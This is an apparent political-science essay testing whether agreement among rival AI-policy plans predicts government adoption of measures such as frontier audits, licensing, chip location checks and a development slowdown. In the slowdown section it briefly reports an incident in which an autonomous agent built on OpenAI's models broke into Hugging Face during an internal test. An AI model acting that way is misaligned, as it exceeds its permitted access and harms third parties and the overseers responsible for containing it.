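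### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have three main methods, according to Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*.

*Process tracing* follows a decision step by step, from what a group wanted, through its contacts with officials and their response, to the outcome. A researcher who knows a few cases well can weigh rival explanations for each. But some steps leave no record. If lobbyists met a minister in private, a strict researcher who finds no record may conclude that nothing happened, so the method tends to underestimate influence. Interviews don't fill these gaps well, because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also lack a standard for what counts as a lot of influence. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that helped stop a European compensation fund for oil pollution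 and pushed the decision to the international level, as it had wanted. The case study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

Researchers can instead measure *attributed influence* by asking the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts who was influential. This is easy, and the answers can take account of private contacts, but they are only perceptions. On European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had all the influence. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

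*Preference attainment* measures influence by comparing what actors wanted with what they got. It works for large numbers of decisions and can detect influence that nobody saw, but it tends to overestimate influence because a group can score well without having done anything.

Testing whether plan agreement predicts adoption is a version of preference attainment, with endorsed measures as the preferences and adopted measures as the outcomes. Requiring several rival camps to share a preference changes which preferences are counted, but it adds no information about how the outcome came about.

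Two of Dür's other warnings apply to AI plans. First, a group can be influential by preventing something worse. If Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments helped to defeat a licensing bill, a count of adopted measures would miss that influence. Second, scoring groups by how close the outcome came to their wishes understates the influence of those with extreme aims. Suppose AI law is rated for strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban). A moderate camp wants 3, a radical camp wants 10, and the law ends up at 3. The moderate camp seems to have won completely. But if the law would have stopped at 1 without the radicals' campaign, they moved it by two points, which the score doesn't measure.

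Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing and preference attainment err in opposite directions. He admits that it's unclear what a researcher should do when the two methods disagree.

### Swiss energy policy

Measures of influence can disagree badly. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed organisations involved in Swiss energy policy and got usable answers from 312. Each rated its own influence on a six-point scale and named the organisations it thought influential. The researchers then compared the organisations' written answers to official consultations on two energy and climate bills with what parliament passed, using 44 items.

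Organisations' positions matched the outcome 61 per cent of the time, yet more than half of the organisations appeared on nobody's list of influential ones. Organisations that rated their own influence highly also tended to have a reputation for influence, though the link was modest. Reputation and preference attainment (how far outcomes matched an organisation's positions) showed no common trend.

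The measures even gave opposite answers about money. The researchers sorted annual political budgets into seven bands, from under 5,000 Swiss francs to over a million. Their published coefficients imply roughly these figures for an organisation that doesn't represent business:

| Measure | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating, from 1 to 6 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Times others named it as influential | 0.3 | 21 |
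| Chance that its position on an item matched the outcome | 68% | 61% |

The fall in the last row is small, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers replaced budget with the number of political staff. They suggest that richer organisations scored lower either because they ran more public campaigns, which were associated with lower attainment, or because the first drafts of the bills already contained what they wanted, so parliament's changes could only lower their scores.

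The second explanation is a concern for tests of AI plans because a study that begins with the published bill misses any influence a camp had while staff were drafting it. A camp that persuaded the drafters early could look like one that merely agreed with them.

### How strong a piece of evidence is

Process tracing is the only one of the three methods that looks directly for the causal links. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) grades evidence by whether it would have to exist if the explanation were true, and whether finding it would be enough to establish the explanation. The four combinations of answers give four tests, applied below to the claim that a plan supplied the text of the invented recorder rule.

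| Test | Evidence | If found | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister gave a speech about AI accidents | Helps slightly | Hurts slightly |
| Hoop | Officials had access to the plan before they decided | Keeps the claim alive | Rules it out |
| Smoking gun | The rule repeats an odd phrase from the plan | Strong support | Hurts somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file, with a source for every clause, credits the plan | Confirms the claim and rules out rivals | Rules it out |

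Evidence of the last kind is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Collier also warns against treating the categories rigidly, because the same fact can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else the researcher knows.

The grading draws informally on Bayesian logic, as Bennett (2014) notes in *Process Tracing with Bayes*. If H is the claim and E the evidence, then

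odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that the plan supplied the rule's text. If it did, officials certainly had access to the plan. If it didn't, there is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that they had access anyway, since the plan was online. Establishing access raises her estimate only to 26 per cent. Now suppose an odd phrase from the plan would appear in the rule 20 per cent of the time if officials had used the plan, and 1 per cent of the time if they hadn't. Finding the phrase raises the estimate from 20 to 83 per cent. Failing to find it lowers the estimate only to 17 per cent, because drafters usually rewrite what they borrow.

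A shared phrase is evidence of influence only if it is unusual. Bommasani and colleagues built California's report on frontier AI around the principle "trust but verify". A senator who used those words might instead have got them from Ronald Reagan, who made them famous in arms control.

Wording copied from a plan into a law doesn't establish that the plan led to the law's adoption. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article cites Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations aren't always mutually exclusive. Officials may have copied a clause into a law that they would have passed anyway because it was cheap. The plan would then have affected the law's content but not its adoption.

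Weaker evidence can also make a claim of influence persuasive. Dür cites a study by Maria Green Cowles, who argued that an association of large industrial companies helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the association's access to leaders, the resemblance between its ideas and the decisions, and the timing. An analyst could assemble the same three kinds of evidence to argue that Ball and Kokotajlo influenced California's whistleblower protection, although the legislature had drafted the clause before they proposed it in TIME.

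### Drafts of the California report

Few AI policy documents have as good a public drafting record as the California report. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form, received over 60 submissions, and described the criticisms and the changes they had made in the final version of 17 June. Some of the changes match criticisms closely enough to suggest a connection.

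| Feedback on the March draft | Change in the June version |
|---|---|
| Say more about whistleblower protections | Mentions protections for people who aren't employees |
| Some wanted to keep thresholds based on computing power, others to dismiss them more firmly | Stronger criticism of relying on computing power alone |
| Define precisely which incidents developers must report | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |
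| AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were | Fuller discussion of rewards as well as deterrents |

The text changed after people asked for changes, which is good evidence of influence, but not proof, because the authors credit the revisions jointly to further review, feedback and rapid change in the field. On computing power, for example, critics on one side got roughly what they asked for. But developers had meanwhile been shifting computing power from training models to running them, which weakens thresholds based on training compute whether or not anybody writes in. The authors also say that they disagree with many of the criticisms they received.

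The summary of the submissions leaves out the names of those who sent them, as the feedback form had led respondents to expect. An analyst can therefore tell that academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions, but not which group asked for what. Some respondents published their own submissions. If one of those asked for something that nobody else mentioned, and it then appeared in June, that would be fairly good evidence of influence.

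Narayanan reviewed the draft, so he passes the hoop test. The shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence. The March draft had a section on "adverse event reporting", and he and Kapoor listed it among their "no regret" policies in April. He might have taken the idea from the draft or encouraged its authors to include it. But medical regulators had used the term for decades, and some of the report's authors had already helped write a similar recommendation for a federal advisory committee.

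Influence on the report wouldn't amount to influence on the law either. The authors took no position on any bill, and legislators gave SB 53 a revenue threshold against the group's advice. A respondent who could prove that she had got the report to cover non-employees would still have to explain why late amendments removed contractors from SB 53. She would need evidence that she influenced the report and that the report influenced the law, and the second is at least as hard to document.

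### Three governments that asked for comments

Most governments record much less about what they did with advice. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and examined, among other things, whether each government showed that it had used what people sent in.

| Country and subject | Comments | What the government published afterwards | Change it linked to comments |
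|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, safe and responsible AI (June–August 2023) | 510 | An interim response matching concerns to actions | A temporary expert group to advise on guardrails |
| United States, AI models with public weights (February–March 2024) | 326 | A report noting that officials had sought comments | None shown |
| Colombia, national AI roadmap (January–February 2024) | 73 | A final roadmap said to be "improved" by comments | No specific change identified |

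The dates undermine some of the official accounts. The American official in charge said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that his agency had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation, which stayed open for another six days. Colombia's science ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. When the researchers asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions, but the roadmap doesn't mark any. The ministry had consulted academics and industry before the draft appeared, so anyone who influenced the roadmap probably did so then, as the Swiss study would suggest.

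Australia's record is better because officials cited individual submissions, including ones from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous member of the public. But demand for specialist oversight was widespread, so the expert group, which operated until 30 September 2024, can't be credited to any single respondent. Advisory groups are also among the easiest things for a government to offer. And when officials credit the public with a decision, that is attributed influence, and officials have a reason to look responsive.

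Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive". That is a fair judgement of how they treated the public, since respondents can't tell whether their comments mattered if officials change a text without saying so. It is weaker as a finding about influence, because a government that changed its text without saying so would get the same verdict as one that changed nothing. The sample also probably makes governments in general look better than they are, because the researchers picked countries that publish the comments they receive. Some countries, such as Canada, withhold them for privacy reasons.

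The White House published the replies to its 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan, but no draft from before the consultation. An analyst can therefore look for wording that the replies and the plan share, but can't see whether the plan's text changed.

### When an official has read the plan

Axios reported, without giving a source, that Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*. Vance had said much the same in May 2025, when he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast (Kokotajlo). This is good evidence that the scenario reached a senior official, and most plans have no such evidence.

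It is poor evidence that the scenario changed anything. Since *AI 2027* recommends nothing, at most it could have changed how seriously Vance took the subject. If Kingdon was right that prominent politicians set the agenda, this might matter a good deal, but his public statements are hard to read either way:

- In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI development and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.
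- The same month he told companies that if they were building Frankenstein they should stop, a remark that Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats as part of a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy.
- In a speech at Samford University he warned that progress in AI could turn Americans into something like hired slaves in their own country, as the Russian news site Infox.ru reported in *Вэнс* (2026) on 2 December.

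Someone alarmed by *AI 2027* might say all of this, but so might a politician who had never read it and knew that voters worried about AI and distrusted AI companies. The scenario could even have made a politician who read it less willing to slow down, since its plot centers on a race with China that he might want to win.

Officials also choose what they read, and those who pick up a long scenario about superintelligence probably already take the subject seriously. If they went on to do more about AI than their colleagues, the difference might have existed before they read it. Better evidence of influence would be that an official changed his position soon after reading, on a point where the document differed from what he was hearing elsewhere, or that his staff asked the authors for their draft text.

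### Traces in the other direction

The same tests apply to governments' influence on plans, and the evidence is usually better because plan writers cite their sources, as Fist and colleagues did with the pending bills and Ball and Kokotajlo did with SB 1047. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues cites bills then before legislators in Illinois and New York that would make frontier companies publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Neither state can therefore have got those ideas from the report, though it may have helped their supporters later.

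Plans routinely cite bills, while statutes almost never cite plans. An analyst who counted documented links would therefore find more influence from governments on plans than the reverse, even if the two were equally strong. She could reduce this bias by ignoring citations and using only evidence available for both kinds of document, such as access, timing and unusual wording.

Official vocabulary in a plan is weak evidence that the government influenced it. An author who writes about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, is only using the agency's name. It is just as hard to prove that officials borrowed words from the plans. Infox.ru notes that President Trump also speaks of "superintelligence", a word that ControlAI, MIRI and Hendrycks and his co-authors all use. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it as the title of a widely read book in 2014, and AI companies use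 it often.

A plan's wording sometimes suggests that the plan and a government policy have a shared cause. In Plan A's storyline, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that AI is getting out of control. The phrase apparently refers to Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials in Washington had also been watching. If the government adopted one of Plan A's measures, an analyst would have to ask whether Mythos had prompted both the proposal and its adoption.

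## Five measures checked against the record, 2023 to 2026

Dates can rule out some claims of influence even where no document settles them. The five measures below range from testing programmes that two governments run to a slowdown that no government has agreed to. The table that follows also includes California's transparency duty.

All five measures are coded the same way. A measure is convergent once two rival camps have endorsed it and no camp opposes it. The threshold is two because requiring three would leave very few measures to count. The camps are ControlAI, Hendrycks and his co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, MIRI, the AI Futures Project and the Institute for Progress. The joint essay in Asterisk counts as two camps endorsing on one date. Agenda entry is the earliest bill, hearing, consultation or official programme found, and every status is as of 4 December 2026.

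### Government bodies that test frontier models

The idea that governments should examine advanced AI themselves is older than any of the plans. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do. Britain did something similar in April 2023, when it announced a £100 million task force on large AI models. It opened its AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both governments acted without a statute, so the measure reached grade 2, executive action.

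*A Narrow Path* appeared eleven months later, so every endorsement in the six documents came after governments had adopted the measure. In a policy brief, ControlAI acknowledges that the British and American governments had already opened their institutes. It goes further and asks for independent regulators that could license frontier developers and enforce safety standards. The Institute for Progress became the second camp to endorse the institutes when it asked Congress to fund the American one, by then called CAISI. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors mentioned government evaluations only as an option.

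The best case that the plans influenced governments comes from the years after 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and could have closed the American institute too, but his administration kept it under a new name. By June 2026 it had agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Camps that wanted the institute to survive and grow argued for this before officials had decided, so they could have influenced the decisions. Some of the ideas behind the plans had also reached officials before the plans existed. The British task force's advisers in 2023 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed that year's open letter asking for a pause in AI development.

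The case against is stronger. Leading companies had promised Britain early access to their models in June 2023, so testing never faced much opposition. CSIS links the White House's renewed interest in testing in 2026 to Mythos, a model Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Officials then considered compulsory government review but settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

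Compulsory testing counts as a separate measure. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to require it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review it, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. ControlAI endorsed this version early, but it represents only one camp, and it was asking for a regulator with far more power than the bill provides.

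### Independent audits of frontier developers

The government moved first on audits. In April 2023, the US Commerce Department consulted on how audits of AI systems should work, two and a half years before any two of these camps endorsed audits together. California legislators then proposed requiring audits in two bills, but SB 1047 did not become law and they later cut the requirement from SB 53.

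New York also dropped the duty. CSIS reports that an early version of the state's RAISE Act included it, but the provision met fierce opposition and was missing from the text Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers covered by SB 53 or the RAISE Act need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year, probably only a handful. From 1 January 2028, they must hire independent auditors every year. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will see redacted summaries. The measure is at grade 3 because the law has been enacted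 but the audit duty has not yet taken effect.

The federal government has gone less far. A draft bill of 4 June 2026 would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

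At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). This is a grade 1 pledge. The terms CNA lists give no government a right to see what the companies' auditors find, whereas Illinois will receive its auditors' full reports.

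The camps agreed on audits in the Asterisk essay of November 2025. California's working group had already cited an Illinois bill with yearly outside audits in its June 2025 report, so the endorsement came after the bill was public and about six months before the Illinois legislature voted.

An argument that the essay had influence would start with who signed it. A legislator who knew that Kokotajlo and Narayanan both wanted independent auditors had reason to think that audits had support from more than one faction. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. National Law Review reports that AI safety advocates and industry both backed it.

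But New York legislators could read the same essay, and their law has no audit duty. The camps' agreement was the same in both states, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed. Company support may explain the difference, because a bill is feasible when one of its main targets supports it, whoever else agrees with it. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and on the day the Illinois House passed it, the company published a governance framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

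### Licensing of frontier development

A licensing rule would require a company to get the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Muehlhauser's list included the idea in April 2023. On 16 May that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee, and his testimony is the measure's agenda entry. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from AI:FAR, a research programme at the University of Cambridge, was online by May 2024. It went further, proposing a ban on unlicensed training, with criminal liability for very high-risk models.

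ControlAI endorsed licensing in October 2024, and in November 2025 MIRI proposed that an international body approve medium-sized training runs. Two camps therefore support licensing, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already listed licences to build powerful AI among the nonproliferation policies they reject, so it doesn't count as convergent.

No American government has adopted licensing. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The legal grade for licensing is therefore 0.

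In practice the line between voluntary review and licensing is less clear. Within weeks of the order, the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter post that compares the order's parts to those of a licensing regime. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A developer that expects trouble for releasing a model without consent may treat a voluntary review as a licence. The grades wouldn't capture this because they record only what the law requires.

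Proposals for a formal licence multiplied in the autumn:

- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported from a Reuters story.
- On 1 October, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework under which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones a charter from a new authority. It isn't yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
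- On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

ControlAI's endorsement is in-window if the window opened with the May 2023 hearing. It is early if the 2023 debate ended and a new window opened with Mythos in April 2026. The same choice arose with California's two bills, where the earlier date had better support. The earlier date also has better support here, because Altman had proposed Schiff's idea of requiring a licence before release to the Senate three years earlier.

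On the most generous reading, ControlAI kept a proposal in circulation after Washington had lost interest in it, so it was available when Mythos made legislators want one. Kingdon expected specialists to influence policy in this way. Supporting this reading would require evidence that Schiff's staff took something from ControlAI that they could not have got from the 2023 hearings or the administration's own practice, and none has turned up.

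Company support is the usual explanation for adoption, but it doesn't fully account for what happened in 2023 either. The best-known developer in the field publicly called for licences, but Congress didn't create them.

### Location checks on exported AI chips

This measure would require exporters of advanced AI chips to verify where the chips are after sale. Muehlhauser's April 2023 list included chip tracking. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, worked out in *Location Verification for AI Chips* how a chip could show roughly where it was by exchanging timed signals with trusted servers.

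In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended tracking exported chips, partly through location features in their firmware. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act two months later, so one camp was early by the bill's date. MIRI became the second camp to recommend tracking in November 2025 and the AI Futures Project the third in July 2026, both in-window. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can enforce chip export controls, but they don't discuss location checks, so they are coded as silent. A coder who read their doubts as opposition would remove the measure from the convergent list.

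| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Muehlhauser lists chip tracking |
| 2024 | Brass and Aarne describe a method |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a model that alarms Washington |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| April 2025 | A House committee reports that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips |
| May 2025 | Legislators introduce the Chip Security Act |
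| 23 July 2025 | The AI Action Plan tells agencies to explore location checks |
| November 2025 | MIRI's draft treaty |
| March 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee passes the bill |
| July 2026 | Plan A |
| 3 December 2026 | Last committee chairman agrees to add it to the defence bill |

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon, had easy access to officials. Their plan came out before the bill and the Action Plan, and both contain something the plan recommended. Judged by access, resemblance and timing, this is the strongest case for influence among the five measures.

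DeepSeek weakens this evidence. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House committee that investigated DeepSeek presents the bill as a response to the concerns in its report on the company. If DeepSeek's January release opened the policy window, the March plan also appeared after it opened, and the plan and the bill were responses to the same news. Two months is also a short lead for a bill that needed technical drafting. The bill's later progress followed scandals. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China shortly before the committee passed the bill 42 to 0, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls the case the decisive trigger.

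In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues say the scandal added momentum to the push for chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve attaching the Chip Security Act to the bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so adoption is likely, but on 4 December the grade was still 0.

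Opposition from industry faded over the same months. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to run software that can track its processors. Foster's account suggests that the measure was always more feasible than the industry admitted, and that an analyst who scored feasibility from companies' public statements would have rated it too low.

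The bill might not require what the plans asked for. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the committee's text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, and gives it a year to impose them. Eastland describes the version heading for the defence bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. A generous coder would accept a regular stock count as meeting the plans' request, since someone checks where the chips are, but it would fall short of what Brass and Aarne wanted.

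The camps also wanted the checks for different reasons. Congress wants to keep American chips out of China. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, each country would learn where the other's chips are, and Plan A estimates that the two could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The Chip Security Act would give China no such information. If it passes, the count will credit the AI Futures Project and MIRI with the half of their request that one country could adopt alone.

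### An agreed slowdown of frontier development

The earliest prominent proposal was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The institute asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

Three camps have since asked governments to agree on different limits. ControlAI wants a 20-year prohibition, MIRI wants a ban on the largest training runs, and the AI Futures Project wants a shared ceiling that rises. Astral Codex Ten sums up the aim of Plan A as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety. Plan A treats going too slowly as a risk, partly because arms control deals tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A also calculates that a country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of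 its chips would need over a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which limits how long the deal can take.

All three camps endorse the measure when it is worded broadly, as "rival states agree on enforceable limits to frontier development". Any version precise enough to write into a treaty has only one supporter. Hendrycks and his co-authors call a moratorium unviable, so even the broad version isn't convergent.

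In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an autonomous agent built on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This is the earliest federal bill found that would let officials order a slowdown. It matches the plans only loosely, because the power is domestic and meant for emergencies.

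The bill's wording suggests that the breach did not cause it, despite the two-day gap between them. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that the company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill as drafted would probably not have applied to it. The sponsors more likely wrote most of the text beforehand and used the news to introduce it, which fits Kingdon's account of advocates who have a proposal ready when a policy window opens.

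The breach matters more for what followed. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July, the same month as the breach, so a record kept by month can't show which came first. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for industry coordination on the speed of development and for international cooperation. Executives and legislators who spoke up after 21 July had all heard about the breach, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them persuaded the others.

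That objection does not apply to the plans themselves. Plan A appeared in the week after 4 July, and ControlAI and MIRI had published their plans long before. But Plan A came only about two weeks before the Kill Switch Act, too late for Lieu's staff to have built the bill around it. It also came after Mythos, which had already changed the debate in Washington.

In December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which matches the camps' worries more closely. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

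The best case for influence rests on that draft. A government limit on how fast capabilities may grow resembles Plan A's moving ceiling, and automated AI research is the central danger in *AI 2027*. A drafting file from one of the three sponsors would settle whether they drew on either document. But the draft followed the breach, Amodei's essay and a midterm election, so the sponsors had plenty of reasons to write about pace without reading a plan. In one exit poll from that election, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

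No bill described here would bind China or any other rival, so an agreed slowdown is at grade 0. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

### Six measures in one table

The last column below compares the date the second camp endorsed each measure with the dates of the measure's agenda entry and decision. California's transparency duty has two verdicts because its agenda entry could be either SB 1047 or the amended SB 53.

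| Measure | First proposal found | Second camp endorses | Agenda entry | Grade on 4 December 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety measures | 2024, SB 1047 | April 2025 | 2024 (SB 1047) or July 2025 (SB 53) | 4: in force in California | In-window or early |
| Government testing bodies | 2021 | 2026 | April 2023 | 2: executive action, UK and US | Late |
| Independent audits | April 2023 | November 2025 | April 2023; Illinois by June 2025 | 3: Illinois statute; federal pledge at 1 | In-window |
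| Licensing | April 2023 | November 2025, but one camp opposed | May 2023 | 0 | Not convergent |
| Location checks on chips | April 2023 | November 2025 | May 2025 | 0: attached to the defence bill | In-window |
| Agreed slowdown | March 2023 | November 2025, but one camp opposed | July 2026, domestic power only | 0 | Not convergent |

Four of the six measures are convergent. Their adoption rate depends on which adoptions count and whether a camp's opposition disqualifies a measure.

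| Rule | No camp opposed | Opposition ignored |
|---|---|---|
| All counted (grade 2 or higher) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Only if two camps came before agenda entry, dating transparency from SB 53 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Only if two camps came before agenda entry, dating transparency from SB 1047 | 0 of 0 (no rate) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Only binding adoption (statute enacted) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

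The 75 per cent rate does not establish that agreement predicts adoption, even though governments adopted neither of the two measures that a camp opposed. One of the three successes is government testing, which Britain and the United States had adopted before any of the six documents existed. Requiring the camps to have come first removes testing, audits and chip checks, and leaves a rate based on a single California statute. With the better-supported date for that statute, no convergent measure meets that requirement.

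The binding rule is nearly as fragile. Only California's duty is in force, so counting only duties that already bind someone lowers the rate to 1 of 4. If Congress passes the defence bill with the Chip Security Act in it, the first rule will give 4 of 4 and the last 3 of 4. The rate under the early-endorsement rule won't change, because only one camp endorsed location checks before the bill.

Company support tracks which of the four convergent measures governments adopted better than agreement does, because the plans agree on all four. Developers had accepted testing and OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits, while the chipmakers' association still opposed location checks in March 2026. CSIS similarly finds that modest state bills that mirror what companies already do have passed, while the most demanding have failed. Licensing doesn't fit this pattern, but it is only one case.

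These six cases illustrate the method but cannot estimate an effect of agreement. Their outcomes were known in advance, and they were chosen partly because those outcomes differ, so the adoption rates reflect the selection as much as what governments did. There are also too few cases. If three adoptions fell at random among six measures, all three would be among the four convergent ones 20 per cent of the time (4 of 20 possible arrangements). Even if the chip measure becomes law, so that all four convergent measures and neither of the others have been adopted, chance alone would produce that split one time in 15.
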